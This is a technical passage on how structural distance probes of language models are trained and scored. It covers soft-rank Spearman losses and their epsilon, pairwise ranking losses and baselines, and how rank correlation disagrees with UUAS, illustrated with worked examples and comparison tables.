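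In the rows with a single block, the gradient is not zero even though the order is perfect. It raises the shortest prediction, 0.6, and lowers 1.1, which brings the predictions for the three edges closer together. The loss reaches zero when the predictions increase linearly with the gold mid-ranks. For this sentence, that requires the step from one edge to two to be 2.5/1.5 times the step from two edges to three. In a ten-node chain, the largest step would be between one edge and two, and the smallest, between eight edges and nine, would be less than a fifth of that size. Diego-Simón and colleagues choose their loss because it does not assume equal spacing. That is correct for exact gold ranks, but a fully pooled loss favours a different fixed spacing, which depends on the number of pairs at each distance.

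### How the probe can change its own ε

Soft ranks depend only on the ratio of the predictions to $\varepsilon$, so a probe can change its effective $\varepsilon$ by rescaling $B$. The angular loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on cosines. A reported $\varepsilon$ is therefore informative only alongside the typical size of the predicted distances.

Training may not find a useful scale for $B$. While all predictions are in one block, stretching them leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to $B$. A plain gradient step therefore lengthens $B$ slightly, by Pythagoras' theorem. At the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ that Diego-Simón and colleagues use, this growth may be slow, so the initial scale of $B$ can matter a good deal.

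Outside the single block, the gradient does act on the scale, but it can increase or decrease it. In the running example, a larger $B$ raises the loss. A larger $B$ lowers the loss when the predictions are in the right order but curve sharply, for instance by doubling with every edge.

Blondel and colleagues train on a different quantity, half the squared difference between the gold ranks and the soft ranks:

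$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (r_i - \tilde r_i)^2.$$

They point out that maximising Spearman correlation is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between true ranks. This equivalence does not hold for soft ranks, because their spread can change. The loss of Diego-Simón and colleagues divides by that spread, so it does not penalise soft ranks for clustering around the average. The squared difference does, so the probe can reduce it by adjusting its scale. In the example, the best factor is 2.4. At that factor the predictions still form one block, so minimising the squared difference amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit of the predictions to the gold ranks, with a unit of $\varepsilon$ per rank.

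The squared difference also needs to be corrected for the number of distances. For untied lists in random order, it averages 17.5 for six distances and about 39.5 million for the 780 distances of a 40-word sentence. Without a correction, long sentences would almost entirely determine how the probe is trained. The normalised loss avoids this, but is undefined if the probe predicts the same distance for every pair.

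### Kim's proofs on invariance and batches

Kim (2025), in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization*, examines soft ranks for a different purpose, normalising a model's inputs. Kim requires such an operator to be monotone invariant and *batch independent*, meaning that its output for one sample does not depend on the other samples in the batch. Common soft ranking operators fail at least one of these conditions.

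The proof about monotone invariance concerns operators like SoftSort, which weight values by the gaps between them. In Kim's two-value example, doubling a gap of 1 changes the output from 0.27 to 0.02 without changing the order. The proof does not cover the projection of Blondel and colleagues, but that projection is not invariant either, because its soft ranks in the table above change when the predictions are multiplied by ten.

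A training loss that depends only on the order of the predictions has no useful gradient, so any rank loss with a useful gradient must give up invariance to monotone transformations. It can still be scale invariant if the training code standardises the predictions first, as Cuturi and colleagues recommend.

Kim explicitly names the projection in the result on batches. The number 0 is the highest entry in the list −2, −1.5, 0 and the lowest in the list 0, 2, 2.5, so its rank depends on the other entries. This is a defect in an operator that should describe 0 by itself, but it is intended for Spearman correlation, because the true rank of a distance also depends on the other distances in its graph. The objection does not apply as long as each list contains the distances of one graph, as in the loss defined by Diego-Simón and colleagues.

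If an implementation put a whole batch into one list, the loss for a graph would depend on which other graphs were in its batch. Padding can cause a similar error. Software usually processes several lists as the rows of one table, and shorter rows need filler values to reach the common length. If the ranking function treats the filler values as distances, they shift the ranks of the real distances. All graphs within each of Diego-Simón and colleagues' datasets have the same number of entities, so their lists need no filler, but lists for sentences may need it because sentences vary in length.

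### Soft ranks of tied gold distances

The formula for $\Psi$ doesn't specify whether the gold distances are soft-ranked too. Soft-ranking both lists is convenient because the same function can handle both. The documentation of *torchsort*, a PyTorch library based on the code of Blondel and colleagues, does this in its example of a differentiable Spearman coefficient. When gold distances are tied, soft-ranking them can change the training target.

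Suppose $a$ pairs have one gold distance, $b$ pairs have the next larger one, and the gap between the two distances is $g$. Isotonic regression first pools each group of equal values, which gives every member the group's mid-rank. The two mid-ranks are $(a+b)/2$ apart. The groups stay separate only if

$$\frac{g}{\varepsilon} \geq \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

If two neighbouring groups don't meet this condition, they merge, and their soft ranks are closer together than their mid-ranks. Neighbouring gold distances in a tree differ by 1, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon \leq 2/(a+b)$, and the pair of neighbouring groups with the largest $a+b$ sets the limit for the whole tree.

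| Tree | Pairs at distance 1, 2, 3 and so on | Largest $\varepsilon$ that keeps all mid-ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 4 nodes | 3, 2, 1 | 0.40 |
| Chain of 10 nodes | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.12 |
| Two joined hubs, each with 4 further neighbours | 9, 20, 16 | 0.056 |
| Star of 10 nodes | 9, 36 | 0.044 |

In the running example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the three groups merge into one block. The soft gold ranks are 2.83, 3.83 and 4.83 instead of 2, 4.5 and 6, so they equal the gold distances plus a constant. The predictions also form one block, so the "soft Spearman" score is the ordinary Pearson correlation of predicted and gold distances, 0.952. The loss then favours equal spacing, an assumption that a rank loss is supposed to avoid. On a star, the distortion does not harm the normalised loss, because a correlation with a list of only two values does not depend on the gap between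 them.

The *torchsort* example has the same problem. It compares the predictions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with the targets 5, 6, 7, 8, 7 and prints a coefficient of 0.8321, which is the Pearson correlation of the raw numbers. The Spearman correlation with exact mid-ranks is 0.8208. The example's gradient is also sensitive to the spacing of the predictions. Neighbouring predictions are exactly one unit apart, which equals the $\varepsilon$ in use. At a spacing of 1.01, each prediction would be alone in its block and the gradient would vanish.

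The remedy is to compute exact mid-ranks for the gold distances once, before training. Gold distances do not change while the probe learns, so they need no gradient and their ranks need no softening. $\varepsilon$ can then be chosen for the predictions alone. Lowering $\varepsilon$ for both lists instead is a poor substitute, because the gold distances in the star need a value below 0.045, at which many predictions may already be alone in their blocks.

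### Checking ε in practice

The most direct check is to count the blocks during training. The loss is a Pearson correlation with the gold ranks when each graph has one block, and it has no gradient when there are as many blocks as distances. If the software does not report blocks, recomputing the loss with the predictions doubled and halved gives nearly the same information. If the loss does not change, it is at one of these two extremes, and the size of the gradient shows which.

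Standardising the predictions first makes $\varepsilon$ comparable between probes. There is then a simple bound. After division by the standard deviation, a list of $N$ distances always forms a single block if

$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{2}{\sqrt{N-1}}.$$

This holds because the averages of two parts of a list with a standard deviation of 1 can differ by at most $N/\sqrt{N-1}$. The resulting bound on $\varepsilon$ is 0.30 for the 45 distances among ten entities and 0.09 for the 528 distances of a 33-word sentence. With $\varepsilon = 1$, every list of five or more standardised distances is fully pooled. Actual lists often pool at a smaller $\varepsilon$. The six predictions in the example keep their true ranks up to about $\varepsilon = 0.32$ and are fully pooled from about $\varepsilon = 0.61$.

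Anyone who trains on soft ranks should therefore also train a probe on plain Pearson correlation with exact gold mid-ranks. That loss doesn't require sorting the predictions or setting $\varepsilon$. If the two probes perform equally well, soft ranking has added nothing. Computing the true Spearman correlation on the training graphs also helps, because comparing a soft training score with a true test score can suggest overfitting where there is none. In the running example, the soft and true scores differ by 0.04 for identical predictions.

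### Evidence that losses on order help

Diego-Simón and colleagues do not compare their loss with another distance loss, so their results do not show whether it trains better probes than Hewitt and Manning's loss on raw values. The evidence for rank-based losses comes from other tasks.

Blondel and colleagues tested their soft ranking operator on *label ranking*, in which a model uses an item's features to put a fixed set of labels in order. They trained linear models on 21 datasets, some adapted from classification problems and some from biological measurements. In one version, they fitted the model's raw scores to the gold ranks by squared error, and in the other they passed the scores through the soft ranking operator first. They chose the settings for each version by cross-validation and measured Spearman correlation on held-out data.

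The soft ranks did better on 15 datasets, about the same on four and worse on two. The largest gain was from 0.70 to 0.77, on a housing dataset, and both losses were 0.01. Only 13 of the 15 improvements are visible at two decimal places. On the datasets where linear models did worst, with correlations below 0.3, the change was never more than 0.01. Soft ranking seems to help a model that already has some signal.

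The experiment is a fair test of adding soft ranks to a squared-error loss, but it does not include a Pearson loss, which would be the natural alternative for a probe. Label ranking is also easier than ranking distances in one respect, because a linear model can adjust each label's score separately, whereas all distances in a graph depend on the same matrix and on shared vectors.

Two studies from 2026 use order losses in settings closer to geometry. *RaCo* (Shenoi, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2026) ranks keypoints, the distinctive spots that software finds in photographs to match two views of a scene. A device with little memory may keep only the top 128 or 256 points of each image, so a point and its counterpart need similar ranks or one of them will drop out. Shenoi and colleagues train a ranking network on the mean squared difference between the soft ranks of matched points, computed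 with the operator of Blondel and colleagues. A second loss term pulls matched points towards the top of the list and unmatched ones towards the bottom.

On two benchmarks, when the number of points was limited, selecting them by this ranking kept more repeatable points than selecting them by the detector's own confidence scores. The ranking also helped when Shenoi and colleagues retrained it for an older detector, SuperPoint. They did not test the two terms separately, so their results don't show whether the Spearman term caused the gain. The Spearman term could not work alone, because both lists of ranks come from the network. If the network gave every point the same score, all soft ranks would be equal and the squared difference would be zero. A distance probe does not have this problem because its gold ranks are fixed.

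*Differential rank preservation manifold learning* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a distance probe. It draws two-dimensional maps of large datasets with t-SNE, which keeps similar items near each other but may change the order of an item's neighbours. The paper adds a loss term that takes each item's ten true nearest neighbours and ten intruders, which are close to the item on the map but not in the data. The term computes soft ranks of the 20 map distances with pairwise sigmoids and rewards the correct order, with more weight on the nearest neighbours. Like Hewitt and Manning's correlation, it compares only distances from the same item.

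As a control, a second set of maps had the same starting point, optimiser and number of steps but no rank term. Across eight datasets, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that reappeared at exactly the right position was between 5 and 28 per cent higher with the rank term than without it. The average share rose from 0.079 to 0.094, so more than nine in ten neighbours were still out of place. The result shows that a soft rank term can change the order of distances when the model is flexible enough. It does not show how much a linear map can change that order, because a probe, unlike t-SNE, cannot move every point freely.

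Unlike the other two groups, Han and colleagues lower the smoothing temperature steadily during training, from 5, at which distant comparisons still produce a gradient, to 0.05, at which the soft ranks are close to true ranks. A probe could use the same schedule with standardised predictions, but with the projection the schedule would have to stop before the predictions separate into single blocks.

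### Pairwise ranking losses

A loss can also reward order without computing ranks. Zhong and colleagues do this for one of the three probes in their work on proof graphs, the one that predicts how deep a step lies in the proof. For two nodes $u$ and $v$ of the same graph, with $u$ one level deeper than $v$ and with predicted depths $\hat z_u$ and $\hat z_v$, they minimise

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\hat z_u - \hat z_v)}\right).$$

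The loss is 0.13 if the prediction for $u$ is 2 higher, 0.69 if the two predictions are equal, and 2.13 if the prediction for $u$ is 2 lower. Comparing neighbouring levels is enough to determine the whole order, because a node at level 3 that is above every node at level 2 is also above everything below those nodes.

Zhong and colleagues instead train their distance probe with squared error for distances and a classification loss for whether two nodes share an edge. But the pairwise loss is easy to adapt by comparing two predicted distances instead of two depths. *Dogs chase black cats* has 11 comparisons between unequal gold distances, eight of them between distances that differ by one. A 33-word sentence has 528 distances and 139,128 comparisons, including ties, so long sentences may require sampling the comparisons.

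The pairwise loss gives the worst mistakes the strongest gradient. The slope for a badly misordered pair approaches 1 in size, so training still moves a prediction that is far from its correct place. With the projection, the same prediction may be alone in its block and get no gradient. The pairwise loss also needs no special treatment for ties, because it skips pairs with equal gold distances. It therefore doesn't pull the predictions for those distances together, whereas a fully pooled soft Spearman loss does.

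The loss still depends on the scale of the predictions. Over the eight neighbouring-level comparisons of the running example, the average loss is 0.36, and making the predictions ten times as large reduces it to 0.003 without changing their order. Once every pair is in the right order, the loss keeps falling as $B$ grows. Standardising the predictions would prevent this. The loss also penalises misordered pairs one at a time, which makes it closer to Kendall's $\tau_a$ than to Spearman correlation, where an error counts for more the further it displaces a rank.

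The loss depends only on differences between predicted depths, so adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Zhong and colleagues also report the mean absolute error of predicted depths for each level of the graph, where rank correlation is undefined. If a probe was trained only on order, these errors are hard to interpret unless its predictions are first fitted to the gold scale. Without that fit, an apparent improvement from one layer to the next could come from a change in the arbitrary constant.

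### Training on the score

When probes are scored by Spearman correlation, a probe trained on soft Spearman correlation has an advantage over one trained on raw error. Its score may be higher because it found more structure or because it used its capacity to fit what the score measures. Hewitt and Manning's probes lack this advantage because they were trained on raw error and evaluated on order and edges. Comparing a Polar Probe score directly with theirs would mix the effects of the loss, the network and the data.

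Held-out data solve only part of the problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues train each probe on 30 graphs, with 20 descriptions of each, and use 50 other graphs for validation and another 50 for testing. They also test on entity names and relation wordings that never occur in training. These precautions are necessary with so few training graphs. They show whether the learned order carries over to new graphs, but a probe can do well on all the held-out data and still fail to capture anything that Spearman correlation doesn't measure.

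Edges are the most obvious thing to check. They make up only 20 per cent of the pairs in a ten-node tree and 5 per cent in a forty-node one, so a soft Spearman loss can fall a long way through better ordering of distant pairs while the probe still fails to separate edges from pairs at distance 2. UUAS on held-out trees would reveal this. Metro maps may contain loops, so they need an edge F1 like that of Zhong and colleagues instead. A raw error, computed after fitting one scaling factor on the validation graphs, would also measure calibration, which no order loss trains.

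Han and colleagues follow this principle. They score their maps by neighbourhood overlap across many neighbourhood sizes, which their loss does not optimise, and by how well labels transfer between neighbours. Their method also does best on those measures, so the gain extends beyond the quantity in the loss.

Controls have to go through the same training as the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues train probes with the same loss on networks with random weights, and Zhong and colleagues train theirs on shuffled gold labels. Both controls measure how high a score the training procedure can reach without the structure being probed for. A more flexible probe or a loss closer to the metric may raise that score. Researchers should also choose $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and the layer on validation graphs, because picking the best of many settings on the test graphs also fits the probe to the test score.

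A single experiment on one set of frozen representations could decide between the losses. It would train the same matrix on raw error, Pearson correlation with gold ranks, soft Spearman correlation at several values of $\varepsilon$, and pairwise comparisons, then score every probe by held-out Spearman correlation, edge recovery and calibrated error. If the soft Spearman probe did best only on held-out Spearman correlation, its advantage would come from fitting that metric.

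## What probes scored by rank correlation have found

Distance probes have reached high rank correlations on parse trees, on human judgements of sentence similarity and on graphs described in a text. A correlation of 0.8 means different things across these settings, because simple baselines do well on some of the data and score close to zero on the rest. These baselines do surprisingly well on parse trees, the oldest application.

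### Parse trees in ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning probed both sizes of BERT as well as ELMo, a slightly older language model whose recurrent layers process a sentence one word at a time. They trained a separate probe on each layer and scored it on held-out sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Source of the distances | DSpr. | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 0.44 | 26.8% |
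| Left-to-right chain | 0.58 | 48.9% |
| Weighted averages of ELMo's word vectors | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 0.73 | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.83 | 77.0% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 0.85 | 79.8% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 0.86 | 82.5% |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 0.87 | 81.7% |

The chain uses no network and no training. The distance between two words is just the number of positions from one to the other. The chain scores 0.58 because words tend to be near the words they depend on.

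ELMo's word vectors depend only on the characters of each word, so *dogs chase cats* and *cats chase dogs* produce the same distances. The vectors still score 0.44, probably because some kinds of word have typical places in a tree. *The*, for instance, rarely has dependents, so it tends to be farther from the other words than a verb is. The weighted averages add some context by combining each word's vector with all the others in the sentence, halving a vector's weight for each position farther from the word.

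The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's word vectors through a randomly weighted layer the same size as ELMo's own and trained a probe on the output. The layer has learned nothing about language, but it mixes information about the surrounding words into each vector, and the probe can use that information. The trees the probe recovered were mostly chains with simple deviations.

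Adding this random layer to the word vectors raises the score from 0.44 to 0.73, and ELMo's trained layer reaches 0.83. About three quarters of the improvement over isolated words appears without training the layer that supplies context, as does about two thirds of the improvement in UUAS. Only the remaining difference, 0.10 in the score and 17 percentage points in UUAS, is evidence that ELMo learned syntax.

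The larger BERT scores 0.14 above the random layer, but this comparison is less exact because BERT is built differently from ELMo and Hewitt and Manning did not probe a BERT with random weights. The baseline is equally strong for their depth probe, where the average Spearman correlation is 0.75 for the random layer and 0.89 for layer 16 of the larger BERT.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in the probe's matrix. UUAS stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows in all three networks, although their vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. A fairly small part of the space is therefore enough to recover the edges. Because they measured this in UUAS, the result does not show how many dimensions are needed to recover the order of longer distances.

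### Parse trees in newer models

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained 64-row probes on 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. The best layer of each model reached a distance Spearman correlation between 0.65 and 0.76 and a UUAS between 56 and 67 per cent. In every model, the scores rose towards the middle layers and fell moderately near the output.

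These figures are lower than ELMo's, and most are close to the random layer's. But the models were tested on different data. Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which is web text annotated with Universal Dependencies, while Hewitt and Manning used newspaper text with an older annotation scheme.

The newer models also process text only from left to right. In *Dogs chase black cats*, they compute the vector for *black* without using *cats*, the word on which *black* depends, whereas BERT uses the whole sentence. Testing whether the newer models represent trees less clearly would require scoring them on the same sentences as BERT, the chain and an untrained network.

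Chen and Chin's main result comes from comparing the predicted distances in questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* The pronoun before the last verb is one edge from that verb in all three trees. In all 13 models, however, the predicted distance between them was shortest in the *think* question, longer in the *see* question and longest in the *expect* question.

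The extra word *to* might explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both the *see* and the *think* question. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to phases, which are units of clause structure in Chomsky's theory of grammar. Dependency trees do not mark phases. A correlation computed within each sentence cannot directly measure a difference in distance between sentences.

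### Judgements of sentence similarity

Distance probes also work on whole sentences. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, used the STS benchmark, which contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They converted each rating to a difference between 0 and 1 and trained a matrix so that the distance between the two sentence vectors matched that difference. Training minimised squared error on the plain distance, and they scored the probe by the Spearman correlation between predicted distances and ratings.

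They averaged the vectors of all *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a model processes, for BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and the encoder of T5, a model that converts one text into another. For *causal* models, which predict each token from the ones before it, they report using the last token's vector, although the caption of the results refers to averages. They trained probes at every layer, with the number of rows ranging from two to the full dimension of the vectors, and repeated each experiment ten times.

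| Model | Best layer without a probe | Best probe | Rows in best probe | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64–128 | 18–22 of 24 |
| ELECTRA large | 0.60 | 0.74 | 128 | 8 of 24 |
| T5 large | 0.54 | 0.74 | 128–256 | 24 of 24 |
| BERT large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 | 22–24 of 24 |
| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 | 11 of 32 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 | 36 of 36 |
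| OPT 30B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 8 | 48 of 48 |

The baseline scores use the distances between the unmodified vectors, without a probe, so a good part of the order is present before any probe training. The probe raises the scores by 0.07 to 0.22.

The best layer varies so much that testing one fixed layer could be badly misleading. With 128 rows, T5 scored 0.36 at layer 22 and 0.74 at layer 24, while ELECTRA fell from 0.74 at layer 8 to 0.49 at the last layer. In most OPT models, the score fell and recovered twice between the first and last layers. Size mattered much less than the type of model, and the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored higher than all the larger ones.

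Very large projections often did worse than small ones. At layer 14 of RoBERTa, the correlation was 0.76 with 64 rows, 0.58 with 128 and 0.54 with 1,024. This drop must come from the training, not the vectors, because a matrix with 1,024 rows can reproduce any 64-row matrix if its other rows are zero.

A large random matrix roughly preserves the order of distances, so a large probe starts with about the same score as the unmodified vectors, which is 0.58 at this layer. The largest probes also end up near that score. Either training stopped before it had changed the matrix much, or further changes fitted the training pairs without improving results on the development data used to decide when to stop. In both cases, the best number of rows depends on the training procedure as well as the model, so it can't be read directly as the number of dimensions the model uses for meaning.

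Nikolaev and Padó also trained probes to tell whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On one version of that task, OPT 30B, a causal model, reached 86 per cent accuracy, and ELECTRA, the best of the BERT-like models, reached 82 per cent. The causal models' low rank correlations therefore do not mean that their vectors contain less about meaning in general.

### Sentence similarity in newer models

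More recent work suggests that much of the causal models' disadvantage came from the choice of vector. A causal model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the meaning of the whole sentence. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen causal models on the same benchmark without training any projection. For Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity of last-token vectors had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the human ratings. When the prompt asked for the sentence's meaning in one word, the correlation rose to 0.77.

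Changing only the prompt produced this score, which equals that of the best probe on RoBERTa. Adding the vector for the same sentence with its words in reverse order raised the score to 0.82. The reversal helps because each word then appears after words that normally follow it.

The prompt's exact wording can change the score a great deal. Mistral 7B scored 0.78 when the prompt asked for a one-word summary and 0.49 when it asked for the sentence's representative word. A low correlation may therefore be due to the prompt, even if the model could represent the similarity well.

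Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. With one common prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 0.80, Llama 3 8B 0.77 and Qwen3 30B 0.74. In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model had the best average over seven sets of sentence pairs. The last layer was consistently worse than an earlier one, whereas Nikolaev and Padó had found that the last layer was best for GPT-2 and OPT.

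Probes also differ in which of a layer's internal vectors they read. *DySem* (2026) compared three kinds of vector in ten models. The accumulated outputs of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, gave the best correlation in 61 of 70 comparisons, and the usual final-layer vectors were best in the other nine.

Models trained specifically to compare texts score higher still. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 for the best of these over ten sets of sentence pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model asked to rate the similarity directly, reached almost the same average. Both results show how closely a model can match the ratings, but neither is a probing result, because specialised training changes the vectors and Gemini's answers are part of its behaviour.

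### Graphs described in a text

Word order is a strong clue to distance in parse trees, and probes rely on it. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that probes are more likely to link two words the closer together they are in the sentence. They lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. Once the subject and verb were three words apart, the share of subject–verb edges recovered correctly had fallen by about 40 percentage points.

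The Polar Probe experiments of Diego-Simón and colleagues remove this clue. A description of a metro map, for example, gives the stops on each line one connection at a time, in random order. It can state each connection in either direction, putting the mall one stop after the lake or the lake one stop before the mall. The probe reads the names from a fixed-order list at the end of the text. This placement also helps because a causal model has processed the whole description by the time it reaches the names.

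Most of the results come from Llama 3 8B, which the paper sometimes calls Llama 3.1 8B. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each of the five kinds of graph. The Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80 around layers 12 to 15. It stayed fairly high in later layers, unlike in earlier work on syntax.

Probes trained on the same network with random weights scored near zero at every layer. Hewitt and Manning's random layer scored 0.73, and the difference comes from the data. In a parse tree, the position and kind of a word help predict distances. Here the graphs are random and the list order is fixed, so neither an entity's name nor its position helps predict which entities are close to it. A probe on an untrained network can fit the training graphs but can't generalize to new ones.

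The unmodified vectors of the trained network also gave distance scores close to chance, so the order of distances is present only in certain directions of the space, which the probe has to find. For sentence similarity, by contrast, the unmodified vectors already gave much of the final score.

#### What raises and lowers the score

The probes did worse on graphs with more entities. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the number of possible graphs grows quickly as entities are added, which makes the problem harder. The network may represent more complicated descriptions less accurately, or the probe may do worse because it has to learn from a small sample of the possible graphs.

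New entity names lowered the scores considerably. Rewording the relations, for instance from *mom of* to *mother of*, had a modest effect, and so did removing the introductory prompt. The training data had only 13 names, and the default probe had 512 rows, or about two million parameters for Llama 3 8B, so part of the matrix may have adapted to particular names. This can't explain the whole result, because the scores on new names were still well above the random baseline. Probes for object layouts also worked on more natural descriptions written by a language model and on descriptions in four languages.

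Diego-Simón and colleagues probed nine checkpoints from the training of OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model, to see when the structure appears. The scores rose gradually and were mostly still rising at the last checkpoint. They also compared Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores increased with model size for all five kinds of graph, although every probe had 128 rows. Untrained models stayed near chance at every size, which suggests that the longer vectors in larger models don't alone explain the increase.

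In Llama, about 32 rows were enough to reach most of the performance. Adding more rows did not consistently improve it, but caused no drop comparable to the one in Nikolaev and Padó's experiments.

#### Scores for relation type

The Polar Probe's scores for relation type peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70. They aren't directly comparable with the 0.80 for distance because the two scores use different lists. For relation type, the list contains every ordered pair of entities combined with every type. The gold value is 1 if the relation holds, −1 if it holds in the opposite direction and 0 otherwise. The predicted value is the cosine between the pair's difference vector and the direction learned for that type.

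Even an ideal arrangement cannot score 1 on this list. Suppose six variables differ only in size and the probe places them on a straight line in the correct order. Of the 30 ordered pairs, ten are neighbours, with gold values of 1 or −1, and the other 20 have a gold value of 0. Every difference vector points up or down the line, so the predicted value is 1 for 15 pairs and −1 for the other 15. The Spearman correlation is 0.58, or about 0.50 if small random errors break the ties between predictions.

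For $n$ variables, the score of the ideal line is $\sqrt{2/n}$. An almost perfect geometry can therefore have a type score between 0.50 and 0.70. The formula also implies that type scores fall when a graph gains entities, even if the arrangement remains ideal. Going from six variables to eight lowers the score by 13 per cent. For social interactions and metro maps, the type score fell by more than half when two entities were added, so this effect probably explains only a small part of the drop.

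### What each correlation compares

The differences between the lists also make it misleading to rank the studies by their best score.

| Study | Values in one list | Gold values | Baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | Distances from one word to the others in its sentence | Edges in the parse tree | 0.73, random layer | 0.87 |
| Nikolaev and Padó | Distances for the sentence pairs of the whole test set | Human ratings | 0.58, unmodified vectors | 0.77 |
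| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Distances between all entities of one graph | Edges on the shortest path | About 0, random weights | About 0.80 |

The parse-tree probe has the highest score, but its lead over an untrained network is much smaller than the Polar Probe's. The Polar Probe's baseline is near zero because the researchers built the data to remove other clues, which is impossible with ordinary sentences. Its larger lead therefore does not make its result several times stronger.

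The sentence-similarity score is stricter than Hewitt and Manning's in one respect, because it puts all the sentence pairs in a single list and so requires one scale for the whole test set. But people's similarity ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so a probe could represent meaning well and still disagree with some of them. Ties in the gold distances limit the scores for trees and graphs in a way that depends on their shape. Comparisons are much safer between layers or models tested on the same items in one study.

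### Links to the model's answers

A probe may find an order of distances that the network never uses. To test for this, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama questions about 500 graphs, such as which variable is immediately greater than *y*. They correlated the probe's errors with the logit of the correct answer, which is the score the model gives that answer before converting all scores into probabilities. They first normalised the errors within each graph so that differences in difficulty between graphs would not produce the correlation.

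Larger errors in relation type went with lower scores for the correct answer, but larger errors in distance did not. The evidence supports a correlation only for relation type, while the paper's abstract states more broadly that the quality of the polar representation correlates with the ability to answer.

The lack of correlation does not prove that the model ignores distance. Each question names a relation and asks which entity satisfies it, so confusing *greater than* with *less than* produces a wrong answer, while an error in the distance between two remote variables may not matter. Questions about the number of steps between two entities would better test whether distance errors affect the answers.

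Research on parse trees has also found little connection between probe scores and behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues compared the scores of structural probes with models' performance on *minimal pairs*, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model judges a pair correctly if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across models, probe scores did not predict performance on the pairs. The study also tested whether, within each model, sentences from correctly judged pairs had a higher UUAS than sentences from misjudged pairs. They did in at least five models for only eight of 67 sets of pairs.

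Correlations cannot show what causes an answer, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also changed the vectors directly. They mapped the probe's direction $p_r$ for a relation type $r$ back into the network's own space with the pseudoinverse $B^{\dagger}$, which reverses the probe's linear map as far as possible. They then added the result to the vector $h$ of the entity that was the correct answer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s B^{\dagger} p_r.$$

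Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $s$ is either 1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the direction made the correct answer more probable and subtracting it made the answer less probable. The opposite effects matter because an arbitrary disturbance would probably lower the probability both times. A further control would be to add random directions of the same length, or to change the vector of an entity that is not the answer.

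This experiment shows that directions for relation types can influence answers, but it does not test whether distances can. Moving one entity along such a direction also changes its distances to the others, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those changes from that of the change in direction. A test of distance would move two entities closer or farther apart along the line between them, keeping the direction the same, and measure whether the model's answers about the number of steps between them change accordingly.

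## When rank correlation disagrees with other scores

Choosing between two probes or two layers is harder when scores disagree. In Hewitt and Manning's results for the larger BERT, layer 15 has the higher UUAS and layer 16 the higher DSpr. The gaps are small and come without margins of error, so they may be due to chance. The two scores may also cover different words, since Hewitt and Manning leave punctuation out of UUAS but mention no such exclusion for DSpr. Other studies have found much larger reversals, most of which have a simple cause.

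### Few edges, many pairs

A tree of $n$ words has $n-1$ edges but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a fraction $2/n$ of the pairs are edges. In a 20-word sentence, that is 19 out of 190. UUAS depends on whether those 19 rank ahead of the pairs that compete with them. A rank correlation over the whole sentence depends on how all 190 distances compare with one another, and 81 per cent of these comparisons involve no edge. Edges are just as rare in the word-by-word lists of DSpr., because a word has slightly fewer than two neighbours on average.

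A reversal can happen even in a four-word sentence. The table shows two probes that make the same predictions for the edges of *Dogs chase black cats* but different predictions for the other word pairs.

| Pair | Gold distance | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs–chase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| black–cats | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dogs–cats | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| chase–black | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
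| Dogs–black | 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| **UUAS** | | 100% | 67% |
| **Spearman, all six pairs** | | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| **Spearman, word by word** | | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Probe A recovers the whole tree but places the longest distance before both distances of 2. Probe B makes only one ordering mistake, placing chase–black before chase–cats, but this causes it to miss one edge of the tree.

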